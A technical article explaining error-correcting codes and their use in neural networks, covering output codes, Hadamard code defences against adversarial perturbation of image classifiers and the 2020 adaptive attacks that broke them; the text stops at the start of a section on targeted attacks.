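# Error-correcting codes inside neural networks as a defence against noise and adversarial perturbation

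## Error-correcting codes and the errors a neural network meets

An error-correcting code is a rule that maps each message to a longer string so that a receiver can detect or correct a limited number of errors in it. Computer memory, compact discs, satellite television and space probes all use such codes. Neural networks, the layered programs behind most current image and language software, are also exposed to errors. Sensors add noise, attackers tamper with inputs, memory cells lose their contents and worn circuits produce wrong sums. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have tried to build codes into the networks, in the labels a network learns to output, in its inputs and inner layers, in its stored weights or in its arithmetic. How much protection a code provides depends largely on where it is applied and on who or what causes the errors.

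The theory of error-correcting codes grew out of unreliable computers. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes two relay machines that Bell Telephone Laboratories built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds. Their 8,900 relays failed two or three times a day. Built-in checks caught these failures before they could produce wrong answers, but the machines ran unattended at night and over weekends, and a detected failure often halted the calculation. Hamming wanted a machine that could also locate the error, correct it and continue.

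### Messages, codewords and distance

A sender encodes a message of k symbols as a longer string of n symbols, called a codeword. The n − k extra symbols are its redundancy, and k/n is the rate of the code. *Essential Coding Theory* (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2026) begins with two binary codes small enough to work by hand.

One of them adds a single parity bit, chosen to make the total number of ones even. With four message bits, 1001 becomes 10010 and 1000 becomes 10001. If 10000 arrives, the receiver can detect an error because the number of ones is odd. But it cannot tell which bit flipped, because flipping the first bit of 00000 or the last bit of 10001 would give the same string. A parity bit can therefore detect one flip but cannot correct it, and it misses two flips because they make the count even again. It can recover one erasure, which is a lost value whose position the receiver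 knows. In 1?010, the missing bit must be 0 because the other bits already contain an even number of ones.

The other code repeats every message bit three times, so four bits become twelve and the rate falls from 4/5 to 1/3. The receiver takes a majority vote in each block of three, which corrects any single flip. For example, it reads 010 as 0. Two flips in the same block, such as 000 becoming 011, make the vote wrong.

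These codes differ in how far apart their codewords lie. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, and the minimum distance d of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. The parity code has d = 2 and the threefold repetition code has d = 3. A code with minimum distance d can fill in any d − 1 erasures, or correct any ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ bit flips, where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

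To prove the limit for flips, suppose the sender transmits the codeword c, t flips turn it into y, and the receiver picks the codeword nearest to y. The receiver can choose wrongly only if another codeword c′ also lies within t flips of y, in which case c and c′ differ in at most 2t positions. If t is at most (d − 1)/2, then 2t is at most d − 1, which is impossible because any two codewords differ in at least d positions. For erasures, if two codewords both matched every surviving symbol, they could differ only in the erased positions. With at most d − 1 erasures, this is impossible for the same reason. The code can't always correct d erasures, because if two codewords differ in exactly d positions and those positions are erased, both match the remaining symbols.

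Flips and erasures can occur together. A receiver can recover the codeword from e flips and s erasures whenever 2e + s is less than d, so a flip in an unknown position uses up twice as much distance as an erasure in a known one.

Repetition uses more bits than necessary to reach distance 3. Hamming's seven-bit code has four message bits and three check bits. Each check bit is a parity bit for a different set of positions, chosen so that the failed checks, read as a binary number, give the position of a single error. For example, flipping the fifth bit of the codeword 0111100 gives 0111000. The check over positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 fails, the check over 2, 3, 6 and 7 passes, and the check over 4, 5, 6 and 7 fails. Written from right to left, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the results are 101, which is five in binary. No seven-bit code with distance 3 can encode more than 16 messages.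 The sets formed by each codeword and its seven one-flip neighbours cannot overlap, and 16 sets of 8 strings already include all 128 seven-bit strings.

All three codes are linear. A binary code is linear if adding any two codewords bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another codeword. The sender can then encode a message by multiplying it by one fixed k × n table of zeros and ones, instead of storing a list of 2^k codewords. The minimum distance of a linear code equals the smallest number of ones in any codeword other than the all-zero one. Linearity matters for neural networks because most of a network's computation is also multiplication by tables of numbers.

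### A small classifier

The running example is a network that reads handwritten digits. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each image enters as 784 numbers, one per pixel. These feed 256 neurons, which feed 128 more, which feed ten outputs, one for each digit.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation. A common activation is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. Its sums can be written as y = Hx, where x is the list of inputs and H is the table of weights. (The bias can be included as an extra column of H.) The layers between input and output are called hidden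 layers. In the digit reader, the first table has 256 × 784 = 200,704 weights, and the three tables together have 234,752, all set during training.

The ten sums in the last layer are called logits. Softmax, the usual final step, converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. A digit whose logit is three units above another's is therefore about twenty times as probable. The network's prediction is the digit with the largest logit. During training, the target is a one-hot code, which has ten positions with a 1 for the correct digit and 0 elsewhere.

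A communication channel is meant to deliver its input unchanged, but a neural network layer transforms its input. A code inside a network therefore has to protect the result of a calculation as well as the data that enter it.

### Four kinds of error

Lu and colleagues write the output of a faulty layer as y = (H + E)x + e. Here E holds the errors in the stored weights and e the errors that arise while the hardware works out the sums. Add a disturbance δ to the input and one line covers everything that can go wrong:

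y = (H + E)(x + δ) + e

Random input noise is a perturbation δ that nobody chooses. Dim light or a cheap sensor shifts the pixel values, and engineers describe the shifts with a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian. This distribution sets no limit on the size of a shift, but large shifts are rare.

An adversarial perturbation enters at the same place, but an attacker chooses it to make the network misclassify the image. It can change a neuron's weighted sum far more than random noise does, even when no pixel moves further. If a neuron has 784 weights, each +1 or −1, and every pixel moves by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 28ε (28 is the square root of 784). An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel in the direction that matches its weight's sign, which moves the sum by 784ε.

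Researchers normally assume a bound on how much an attacker can change the input. In 2019 Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, tested MNIST classifiers against attacks that could change any pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is an L∞ bound, which caps the largest change to any single pixel. An L2 bound instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A real attacker may ignore either bound, and Verma and Swami point out that defences built for one kind of bound usually fail against other kinds of attack, such as rotating the image.

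They also concede in a footnote that the noise in coding theory is, strictly speaking, random, whereas adversarial perturbations are not. This is true of the channels studied by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which flip each bit independently with a known probability. But Hamming's model lets the errors fall anywhere as long as their number stays under a limit, so Guruswami and colleagues call it the adversarial noise model. The harder mismatch is that Hamming distance counts changed positions, and an attacker with an L∞ budget can change all 784 pixels slightly. If the pixels are the symbols of the code, that makes 784 errors, and no code corrects errors in every position.

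Memory faults are the entries of E. Networks often keep their weights in flash memory, whose cells wear out and lose charge. The cells usually fail at random, though an attacker with access to the memory could choose which bits to flip. These faults tend to be few, but a single one can be enormous. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10^38. A corrupted weight also affects every image until somebody repairs it, whereas noise in one photograph spoils only the answer for that photograph.

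The term e consists of computation faults, in which the stored weights are correct but the sums come out wrong. This can happen because the chip is running on too little power, current has worn down its wiring, or a message between two machines picked up noise. Again, the errors are usually random, and physics sets no limit on their size. In their simulations, Lu and colleagues make these faults small and rare, with two wrong entries in a layer's output and a typical size of 0.01, compared with 2 for the weight errors. They chose these values for the simulations, so the values don't show how often real hardware fails this way.

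### Proofs, probabilities and measurements

Some claims of protection hold for every error pattern up to a limit. The distance theorem above is one example, and the main result of *CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is another. It concerns coded neurons, which have adjusted weights and read an encoded version of their inputs. Raviv, Jain and colleagues prove that, for a large family of networks, a coded neuron gives its original answer even if any one of its inputs is missing, whether chance or an attacker removed it. The result does not cover two missing inputs. It also does not correct the network's original mistakes, so a network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 will still do so.

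A guarantee in probability allows some failures and bounds how often they happen. Suppose each bit flips independently with probability p. A threefold repetition block fails when two or three of its bits flip, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, against 0.01 for an unprotected bit. This calculation assumes independence, so the figure of 0.0003 no longer holds if one cause can flip neighbouring bits together. Verma and Swami warn of this in neural networks, where an input that causes an error in one output often causes errors in others.

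Most of the evidence on neural networks is weaker, consisting of measured accuracy. Lu and colleagues introduce random errors into the weights, count how many test images the network still classifies correctly, and average over ten trials. Their result is informative about similar random errors, but not about errors that an attacker places. When the test is itself an attack, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, since a better attack can lower it.

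### Where a code can go

The digit reader processes an image in a fixed order, from pixels through stored weights and sums to logits and a label. A code can act only on errors that reach the point where it is applied. Output codes, which give each class a longer codeword for the network to learn, are applied at the end. They can in principle preserve the right label despite errors at any earlier stage, but they don't repair those errors where they occur. Lu and colleagues judge them a limited protection against faulty weights, whose effects may build up from layer to layer. A code on the weights can restore a damaged weight but can't correct a sum that goes wrong afterwards. Any code also needs hardware to do the checking, and that hardware can fail too, which is the problem of fault tolerance.

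| Where the code sits | What carries the redundancy | Errors the code should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | The network's outputs, which spell a codeword for each class | Adversarial perturbations; computation faults that reach the outputs | Verma and Swami |
| Inputs and hidden layers | The values that a neuron reads | Noise or tampering that erases or flips inputs; computation faults in the layer before | Raviv and colleagues |
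| Stored weights | Extra or reused bits in memory, or fixed equations that the weights must satisfy | Memory faults | Lu and colleagues |
| Arithmetic | Each layer's results, certain combinations of which must come to zero | Computation faults; memory faults that disturb the results | Lu and colleagues |

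## Coding the class labels

An output code replaces each class's one-hot label with a longer codeword, which the network learns to output bit by bit. Its designer sets out the codewords in a code matrix, with one row per class and one column per bit. Each column marks some classes 1 and the others 0, so it poses a yes-or-no question about the image. Here is a seven-bit code for a reader that only has to tell the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 apart:

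| Digit | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bit 1 of a digit's seven-bit codeword indicates whether the digit is a 0, bit 3 whether it is even, and bit 5 whether it is less than 2. During training, the target for an image of a 2 is 0011001. To classify a new image, the network predicts all seven bits, and a decoder picks the digit whose codeword is nearest to the prediction in Hamming distance.

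Suppose the image shows a 2, but the network gets bit 5 wrong and produces 0011101. This string differs from the codeword for 2 in one position, from those for 0 and 1 in three positions each, and from that for 3 in five. The decoder therefore still outputs 2, whether a perturbed pixel or a damaged weight caused the error. Any two rows of the matrix differ in four positions, so the code can correct any single flipped bit.

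A one-hot code has distance 2, because any two of its codewords differ in exactly two positions, however many classes there are. Like the parity code, it therefore cannot correct a flipped bit. With four classes, for example, class 2 is 0010 and class 3 is 0001. If the last bit of 0010 flips, the result is 0011, which is equally close to both codewords.

### Codes for better generalisation

The method for building this matrix dates from the mid-1990s, when Dietterich and Bakiri popularised output codes in machine learning with *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They wanted to improve generalisation, meaning fewer mistakes on examples outside the training set, and were not considering attackers. In their analogy, the correct class is a message sent through a channel made up of the input features, the training examples and the learning algorithm. Too few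 examples or badly chosen features corrupt some of the bits, and the code corrects them.

For the ten digits they give a 15-bit code with minimum distance 7, which corrects any three wrong bits. Their decoder treats each network output as the probability that the bit is 1, without first rounding it to 0 or 1. It adds up the differences between these probabilities and the bits of each codeword, and picks the class with the smallest total. An output of 0.6 where the bit should be 0 therefore adds less to the correct class's total than an output close to 1.

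Dietterich and Bakiri tested the method on tasks such as recognising letters and pronouncing English words. With decision trees, which classify an example by a series of tests on its features, output codes did significantly better than ordinary multiclass trees on six of eight data sets. With neural networks, they did significantly better than one-hot codes on three of five. The gains for networks could be small, as on the pronunciation task, where the share of letters pronounced correctly rose from 72.9% to 74.9%. The questions were harder to learn, since a column may group classes that have little in common. On a data set of spoken letters, the best network for a 30-bit code had 156 hidden neurons, compared with 78 for the one-hot code.

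A code that corrects three wrong bits helps only if the network rarely gets four wrong at once. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore wanted the columns of the matrix to differ as well as the rows. Two similar columns define nearly the same binary task, so a learning algorithm will tend to get both wrong on the same images. Two complementary columns, with every 0 and 1 exchanged, are just as bad, because deciding whether a digit is even is the same task as deciding whether it is odd. With k classes, this leaves at most 2^(k−1) − 1 usable columns. For three classes, the three usable columns form the one-hot code, so output codes can improve on one-hot only when there are more classes.

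Mistakes in different bits were fairly independent in practice, although the same algorithm learns every bit from the same examples and one would expect the mistakes to coincide, even with well-separated columns. Dietterich and Bakiri called explaining this independence the key open problem.

### When the errors are shared

The theory now says more exactly what happens without that independence. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, assume that each binary classifier reports the log-odds of its bit, ln(p/(1 − p)), with some Gaussian noise added. They then ask how much the error rate exceeds that of an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of every class. If the noise is independent from bit to bit, and under a condition on the class probabilities, this excess is at most

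(M − 1) · e^(−κd)

for M classes and minimum distance d. The constant κ grows as the classifiers become less noisy and the leading class becomes more probable. Each additional unit of distance thus shrinks the bound by a constant factor.

Now suppose that part of the noise belongs to a class. An image that looks a little like a 7, for instance, shifts every question that has 7 on its "yes" side. For codes whose codewords are all equally far apart and contain equally many ones, the distance d then works only as well as an effective distance of

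d / (σ₀² + σ_c² · d/2),

where σ₀² is the variance of each bit's own noise and σ_c² that of the noise attached to each class. However large d becomes, this never exceeds 2/σ_c². Kumoi and colleagues prove the same ceiling for every code matrix, so with class-level noise no amount of redundancy brings the excess error down to zero. Noise that shifts every classifier equally is harmless by comparison, at least when all codewords have the same number of ones, because it cancels when the decoder compares classes.

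Kumoi and colleagues' experiments on photographs are consistent with this. With 12 classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs, the excess error fell from 5.1 percentage points at distance 1 to about 0.1 at distance 85, and most of the drop came before distance 36. In another comparison, a code with 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance of its rival had an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher. They measured ordinary errors and did not test attacks. But a perturbation that makes a 4 resemble a 9 would cause much the same kind of shared error, so there is reason to doubt that distance alone can stop an attacker.

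### Verma and Swami's decoder

In 2019, Verma and Swami used output codes to defend against adversarial perturbations. They changed the network's last step, the code, and the way the network produces the bits.

Verma and Swami began with softmax, whose exponentials exaggerate the differences between logits. If an attacker raises one wrong logit to six units above the correct one, softmax makes the wrong class about 400 times as probable as the correct class. The probabilities are close only where the leading logits nearly tie, which is a small fraction of the possible outputs. Verma and Swami regard this as a fatal flaw, since a network under attack will usually be both wrong and confident.

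Their replacement measures how well the output matches each codeword. They write the bits as +1 and −1, and pass every logit through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If s is the resulting list of numbers and C_k the codeword of class k, then class k receives the probability

p(k) = max(s · C_k, 0) / Σ_i max(s · C_i, 0).

The dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products, which gives the correlation. Taking the maximum of the correlation and 0 prevents negative probabilities. A change in one logit, however large, can now change a correlation by at most 2.

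The decoder helps a little even with one-hot codes, where the bits are 0 and 1 and the logistic function maps each logit into that range. Suppose there are two classes and the output is near (1, 0). An attacker who raises only the second logit moves the output to (1, 1), which gives each class a probability of one half. To cause a confident mistake, the attacker must also lower the first logit, whereas with softmax either change would be enough.

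### Hadamard codes and Plotkin's bound

Verma and Swami use the rows of a Hadamard matrix as codewords. This is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. One way to build it starts with a 2 × 2 table whose rows are (+1, +1) and (+1, −1). Placing four copies of this table in a square and reversing all the signs in the bottom right copy gives a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix. Repeating this step twice gives a 16 × 16 matrix, in which any two rows differ in 8 positions. For ten classes, Verma and Swami use the first ten rows.

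A code with distance 8 corrects three flipped bits. Suppose the network outputs the right codeword with t bits completely wrong. The right class then has a correlation score of 16 − 2t. Every other codeword is at least 8 − t positions away from the output, so no other class scores more than 2t. With three wrong bits, the right class scores 10 and the others at most 6. With four, the right class may tie with another at 8. If no bit is wrong, every other class scores 0, so the right class gets a probability of exactly 1. Verma and Swami wanted this property because they also hoped for realistic probabilities.

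No other 16-bit code for ten classes has a larger minimum distance. This follows from Plotkin's bound, which limits the distance of a code with M codewords of N bits to

d ≤ ⌊(N/2) · M/(M − 1)⌋.

The proof counts the positions where each pair of codewords differs, one column at a time. A column with a ones and M − a zeros differs for a(M − a) pairs of classes, which is at most M²/4, so all N columns together give at most NM²/4 differences. Dividing by the number of pairs, M(M − 1)/2, shows that the average distance is at most (N/2) · M/(M − 1), and the smallest distance can't exceed the average. For ten classes, the bound rounded down to a whole number is 8 with 16 bits and 5 with ten bits. The ten-bit one-hot code has distance 2.

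Kumoi and colleagues point out that the first column of a Hadamard code in its usual form is constant. The first of the 16 bits is therefore the same for every class, and a designer can delete it without reducing the distance between codewords.

The argument so far concerns wrong bits, but an attacker changes pixels. Verma and Swami connect the two by approximating the change in the logits as δz ≈ J · δx, where δx is the change in the image and J is the table of rates at which each logit responds to each pixel. If J is about as large in a coded network as in an ordinary one, moving the logits further takes a larger change in the image. They report that J was comparable on several data sets. However, they observed this in particular trained networks, and the approximation holds only for small changes. The code itself does not limit how many bits one perturbation can flip.

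### Separate networks for groups of bits

In an ordinary network, all the output bits depend on the same hidden layers, so a perturbation that disturbs those layers can flip many bits at once. Verma and Swami therefore split each Hadamard code among four networks that share no weights. In a 16-bit code, each network produces four bits.

They tested the models on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The main attack was projected gradient descent. It changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and after every step brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. For comparison they included an adversarially trained model, which had learned from attacked images. Their results for CIFAR-10 were:

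| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax, one network | 775,818 | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| 16-bit Hadamard code, one network | 776,208 | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| One-hot, logistic decoder, two networks | 1,197,978 | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| 16-bit Hadamard code, four networks | 2,317,456 | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit Hadamard code, four networks | 2,631,456 | 89.1% | 57.4% |
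| 64-bit Hadamard code, four networks | 3,259,456 | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| One-hot, softmax, adversarial training | 45,901,914 | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The code alone added little. In a single network, increasing the code's distance from 2 to 8 raised accuracy under attack from 7.0% to 9.9%, still below the 10% expected from random guessing. Splitting a one-hot code between two networks did no better. Only combining a longer code with separate networks made a large difference, and that comparison is confounded because the 16-bit version has four networks instead of two and nearly twice as many parameters. On MNIST, the code helped more by itself, raising accuracy from 8.2% with softmax to 42.1% with the 16-bit code in one network. Using four networks raised it to 92.9%.

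Random noise was a much milder test. When Verma and Swami randomly shifted every CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the softmax network lost 4.9 points of accuracy and the 64-bit model lost 2.1. The new decoder also reduced the networks' confidence on meaningless input. The softmax network assigned some class a probability of 0.9 or more on about 60% of images made of random pixels, while the 16-bit model with four networks did so on 0.1%.

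A model may appear robust only because it is hard to attack by following gradients, a fault known as gradient masking. In 2019, Verma and Swami argued against this explanation for their results because accuracy fell towards zero as they allowed larger changes, as it should when an attack works. But on MNIST, their 16-bit ensemble correctly classified 99.48% of clean images and 100% of those altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The standard form of that attack does not limit the size of the change, so it should almost always succeed, and the 100% score suggests that it was not working properly. A year later, Zhang, Tondi and Barni reported that the ensemble was vulnerable to a properly conducted attack, so the 2019 figures are weak evidence of its robustness.

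### Searching for a better matrix

A Hadamard matrix guarantees the distance between rows but wasn't designed for a particular set of classes, and Verma and Swami left further optimisation of the columns to later work. Ten classes allow 2^9 − 1 = 511 usable columns, which gives far too many sets of, say, 30 to try one by one. Dietterich and Bakiri used local search, which improves a matrix step by step but can't show that the result is the best possible.

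Gupta and Amin, in *Integer Programming-Based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, formulate the choice of columns as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each candidate column has a variable that is 1 if the matrix includes it and 0 otherwise, and constraints enforce the required separation. An exact solver can then find a provably optimal solution. The difficulty is the number of constraints, because many pairs of columns are too similar to use together. When all the columns in a group conflict with one another, a single constraint allowing at most one of them can replace all the pairwise constraints. Gupta and Amin use this technique, called an edge clique cover, together with Plotkin's bound to handle many classes. They report higher accuracy on clean images than with standard codes, and "non-trivial robustness" to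 attackers with full knowledge of the model, without adversarial training.

In a later paper, *Scalable design of Error-Correcting Output Codes using Discrete Optimization with Graph Coloring*, Gupta and Amin extend exact design to larger matrices. They allow constraints that contain products of the unknowns, and draw on graph colouring, the problem of labelling the points of a graph so that no two linked points share a label.

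### Training the bits together

Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, choose rows and columns together and also change the training. They measure how much two columns differ using the variation of information, which is the sum of the information in each column minus twice the information they share. It is 0 for two complementary columns, even though these differ in every bit. They search for a matrix using simulated annealing, a randomised method that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck.

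Their error-correcting neural network trains all the bits at once. The bits share most of the early layers and the final weighted sum, but each has its own block of layers in between. To make the classifiers more diverse, they add a term to the training objective that rewards less certain answers from the individual bits. The decoder correlates the outputs with the codewords, much as Verma and Swami's does, and applies softmax to the result.

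On CIFAR-10, with 30 bits and pixel changes of up to 0.04, the network reached 71.6% accuracy under projected gradient descent. Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble reached 63.1% in the same test, with almost five times as many parameters. On clean images the order was reversed, at 85.1% against 87.5%. Song and colleagues reported gains against three more attacks on the same photographs:

- Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 80.8%, against 68.0% for the older ensemble.
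- Under the blind-spot attack, which rescales the image before applying the Carlini–Wagner method, it was 78.7% against 61.3%.
- Under an attack that alters the most influential pixels one at a time, it was 84.2% against 68.2%.

On CIFAR-100, an 80-bit version kept 36.3% accuracy under projected gradient descent, while an ordinary network fell to 5.3%. On 392 images of German traffic signs, which an attacker had altered using a different network, the coded network reached 79.6% accuracy and an ordinary network 48.2%. In a further CIFAR-10 test with changes of up to 0.03, accuracy was 51.9% with adversarial training alone, 59.6% with the coded network alone, and 69.4% with both.

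In their most informative experiment, Song and colleagues kept the rows far apart but made half the columns redundant. They took 15 columns and added their complements, so half the classifiers learned the same splits of the classes as the other half. Accuracy under projected gradient descent fell from 71.6% to 31.1%, while a separate 15-bit code without any copies had reached 49.9%. The distance between codewords was therefore a poor guide to accuracy under attack in these tests. Removing the diversity term also lowered the accuracy of a ten-bit network from 41.2% to 17.0%.

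With 15, 20 and 25 bits, accuracy under the same attack stayed between 48.5% and 50.2%, but it rose to 71.6% with 30 bits. Song and colleagues suggest why short codes might do badly, but a gradual gain in error correction would not produce such a jump. The scores also depend heavily on the details of the attack. Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble scored 79.2% on MNIST and 63.1% on CIFAR-10 here, compared with 92.9% and 51.5% in its own paper.

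In their supplement, Song and colleagues also tried a more carefully tuned Carlini–Wagner attack and a version of projected gradient descent aimed directly at the bits. A slightly different version of their network kept 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the first attack and 79.1% under the second, more than the main version had kept under the ordinary attack. An attack meant to be stronger should not leave accuracy higher. They suspected that they had not optimised these attacks, and left more effective ones to future work.

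## Whether coded labels withstand an attacker who knows the defence

The argument for output codes as a defence is that codewords are far apart, so an attacker who wants a different label must make the network get many bits wrong. Bit errors should also be nearly independent, so one small change to the image should not cause many at once. The attacker would therefore need a larger change than an ordinary network requires. If this is right, the defence should hold even against a white-box attacker, who has the code matrix, the weights and the program, and who can design an adaptive attack, one made for this particular defence.

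The distance between codewords is known because the designer chooses it. Any two codewords in Verma and Swami's 16-bit Hadamard code, for example, differ in eight positions. Whether that distance stops an attack depends on the decoder and on how the trained network responds when an image changes.

### How far the outputs have to move

If the decoder rounds every output to a bit, the attacker must flip at least four of the 16. Verma and Swami's decoder does not round, so counting flipped bits is misleading. Take two classes whose codewords differ in eight positions, and let a₁ to a₈ measure how well the output agrees with the right codeword in those positions, from 1 for full agreement to −1 for full disagreement. The other eight positions add the same amount to both scores, so the right class stays ahead of this rival as long as

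a₁ + a₂ + … + a₈ > 0.

An attacker can bring the sum to zero by fully reversing four of the eight bits, by weakening all eight until each is undecided, or by reversing one and weakening the other seven to 1/7. Starting from a perfect codeword, the attacker must move the outputs by a total of eight units, compared with two for a one-hot code on the same scale. This difference matters only if the outputs are hard to move.

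### Distance between outputs and distance between images

The code itself does not make the network's outputs hard to change. Suppose there are two classes, with 16 plus signs as one codeword and 16 minus signs as the other, so the distance between them is 16. Suppose also that all 16 outputs have learned the same weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with weights of +1 and −1. If the sum for some image is 39, an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.05 in the right direction shifts it by 39.2. This flips all 16 bits, and flipping just one would have required the same change to the image.

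Real outputs are not identical, and the size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on how much they differ. For small changes, the shortest perturbation (in Euclidean length) that lowers one logit by a given amount lies along that logit's gradient, the direction in which it responds most strongly. Suppose the attacker has to push k logits by an amount a each, and all the gradients have length g. If the required directions coincide, the perturbation has length a/g, whatever k is. If they are perpendicular, it has length √k · a/g, so changing four bits takes a perturbation twice as long as changing one, and changing 16 bits takes one four times as long. If the directions oppose one another, the perturbation must be longer still. But training determines the directions, and the code matrix influences them only indirectly, through the tasks it defines.

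A bound on the network's sensitivity would turn the argument into a proof. Suppose a perturbation of Euclidean length r can't move any logit by more than L · r. A bit whose logit has magnitude m then can't flip until r reaches m/L. If all 16 bits are right to begin with, a rounding decoder tolerates three flips, so its answer is safe until r reaches m₄/L, where m₄ is the fourth smallest logit magnitude. This holds regardless of how the errors are related. The gain over a single bit is modest, though, and disappears if all the logits have the same magnitude.

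### Two questions that are almost the same

Most of the promise of output codes depends on errors being independent. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) contains a theorem about a majority vote among models that fit the data about equally well. If an attack fools each model independently, the probability that it fools the majority falls exponentially with the number of models. A second theorem gives similar bounds for correlated failures, but the protection still depends on the models being diverse and only weakly correlated.

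The columns of a standard code matrix are less diverse than they look. Suppose the first ten rows of the 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix from James Joseph Sylvester's doubling construction encode the digits 0 to 9 in order. Column 2 then has a plus for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so it separates the even digits from the odd ones. Column 10 has a plus for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9. The two columns match for every digit from 0 to 7 and differ only for 8 and 9.

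The same is true of every pair of columns j and j + 8. The first eight of the ten rows are two copies of the 8 × 8 matrix side by side, and only the last two come from the half in which one copy has its signs reversed. So for the digits 0 to 7, the 16-bit codeword is an eight-bit codeword written twice. The eight-bit code has distance 4, so it is guaranteed to correct only one error. If both copies of a bit always failed together, the 16-bit code would be no better. Two failed pairs could produce a tie, and three could produce a wrong label.

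This would matter even without an attacker. Suppose each of the 16 bits is wrong with probability 0.1. Four or more are wrong about 7% of the time if the errors are independent, and 19% of the time if the bits form eight pairs whose members always fail together. We cannot tell from the algebra how often two trained networks would fail together, since they start from different random weights and may learn different features. But in a balanced data set they have the same target for 80% of the images, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

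The guarantee is much weaker if bit errors are not assumed to be independent. Kumoi and colleagues cite a bound that Allwein and colleagues published in 2000. For a code with N bits and minimum distance d, and a decoder that rounds each output to a bit, the share of misclassified examples is at most 2N/d times the average bit error rate, because every misclassified example must have at least d/2 wrong bits. For Hadamard codes with 16, 32 or 64 bits, 2N/d is always 4, so if an attack makes the average bit wrong on a quarter of the images, the bound allows every image to be misclassified. By Plotkin's bound, 2N/d is at least 3.6 for any ten-class code of any length.

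A white-box attacker also searches for a perturbation that changes the combination of bits needed to cause a misclassification. Bits that rarely fail together on ordinary images may well fail together on an image perturbed for that purpose.

### The attack of 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including Verma and Swami's coded ensemble. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, though most had already been through some kind of adaptive test.

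Tramèr and colleagues first became suspicious because of a graph in the original paper, in which the ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn any pixel middle grey, so every test image can become the same grey square. A classifier has to give that square a single label, which is right for about a tenth of the images if ten classes are equally common. Accuracy of 40% therefore meant that the attack was missing perturbations that would have fooled the ensemble. Verma and Swami had cited the steep fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen further.

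The likely cause was the arithmetic in the program. It used tanh to squeeze each logit into a narrow range, took a logarithm and applied softmax, and the attack then took another logarithm to measure the network's error. These steps would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. For a logit of 10, tanh is about 0.999999996, which the common 32-bit format rounds to exactly 1. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², so the program calculates a slope of exactly 0 where the true value is about 0.000000008. A gradient-based attack multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. The attack then has no direction to move in, even though a suitable perturbation may be close by.

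Tramèr and colleagues calculated their perturbations without the squeezing function and the logarithm. They also replaced the usual measure of error with a hinge loss, which compares the score of the right class with that of its strongest rival and copes better with extreme values. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.031, this brought accuracy below 20%. Three simple refinements did the rest:

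- They aimed separately at each of the nine wrong classes.
- They ran each of these attacks from five random starting points.
- They counted a success at any of the 100 steps, even if the last step had lost it again.

Accuracy then fell below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported. The undefended network in the original paper had kept 7.0% accuracy under a weaker attack, so there was no sign of a remaining benefit. However, this result covers only one trained ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether other versions of the defences they broke could improve robustness, and asked for strong adaptive tests of any such claim.

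### Forcing a chosen label

An attacker can usually cause some mistake more easily than a particular one. In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) attempted the harder task, a targeted attack. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the network output it.

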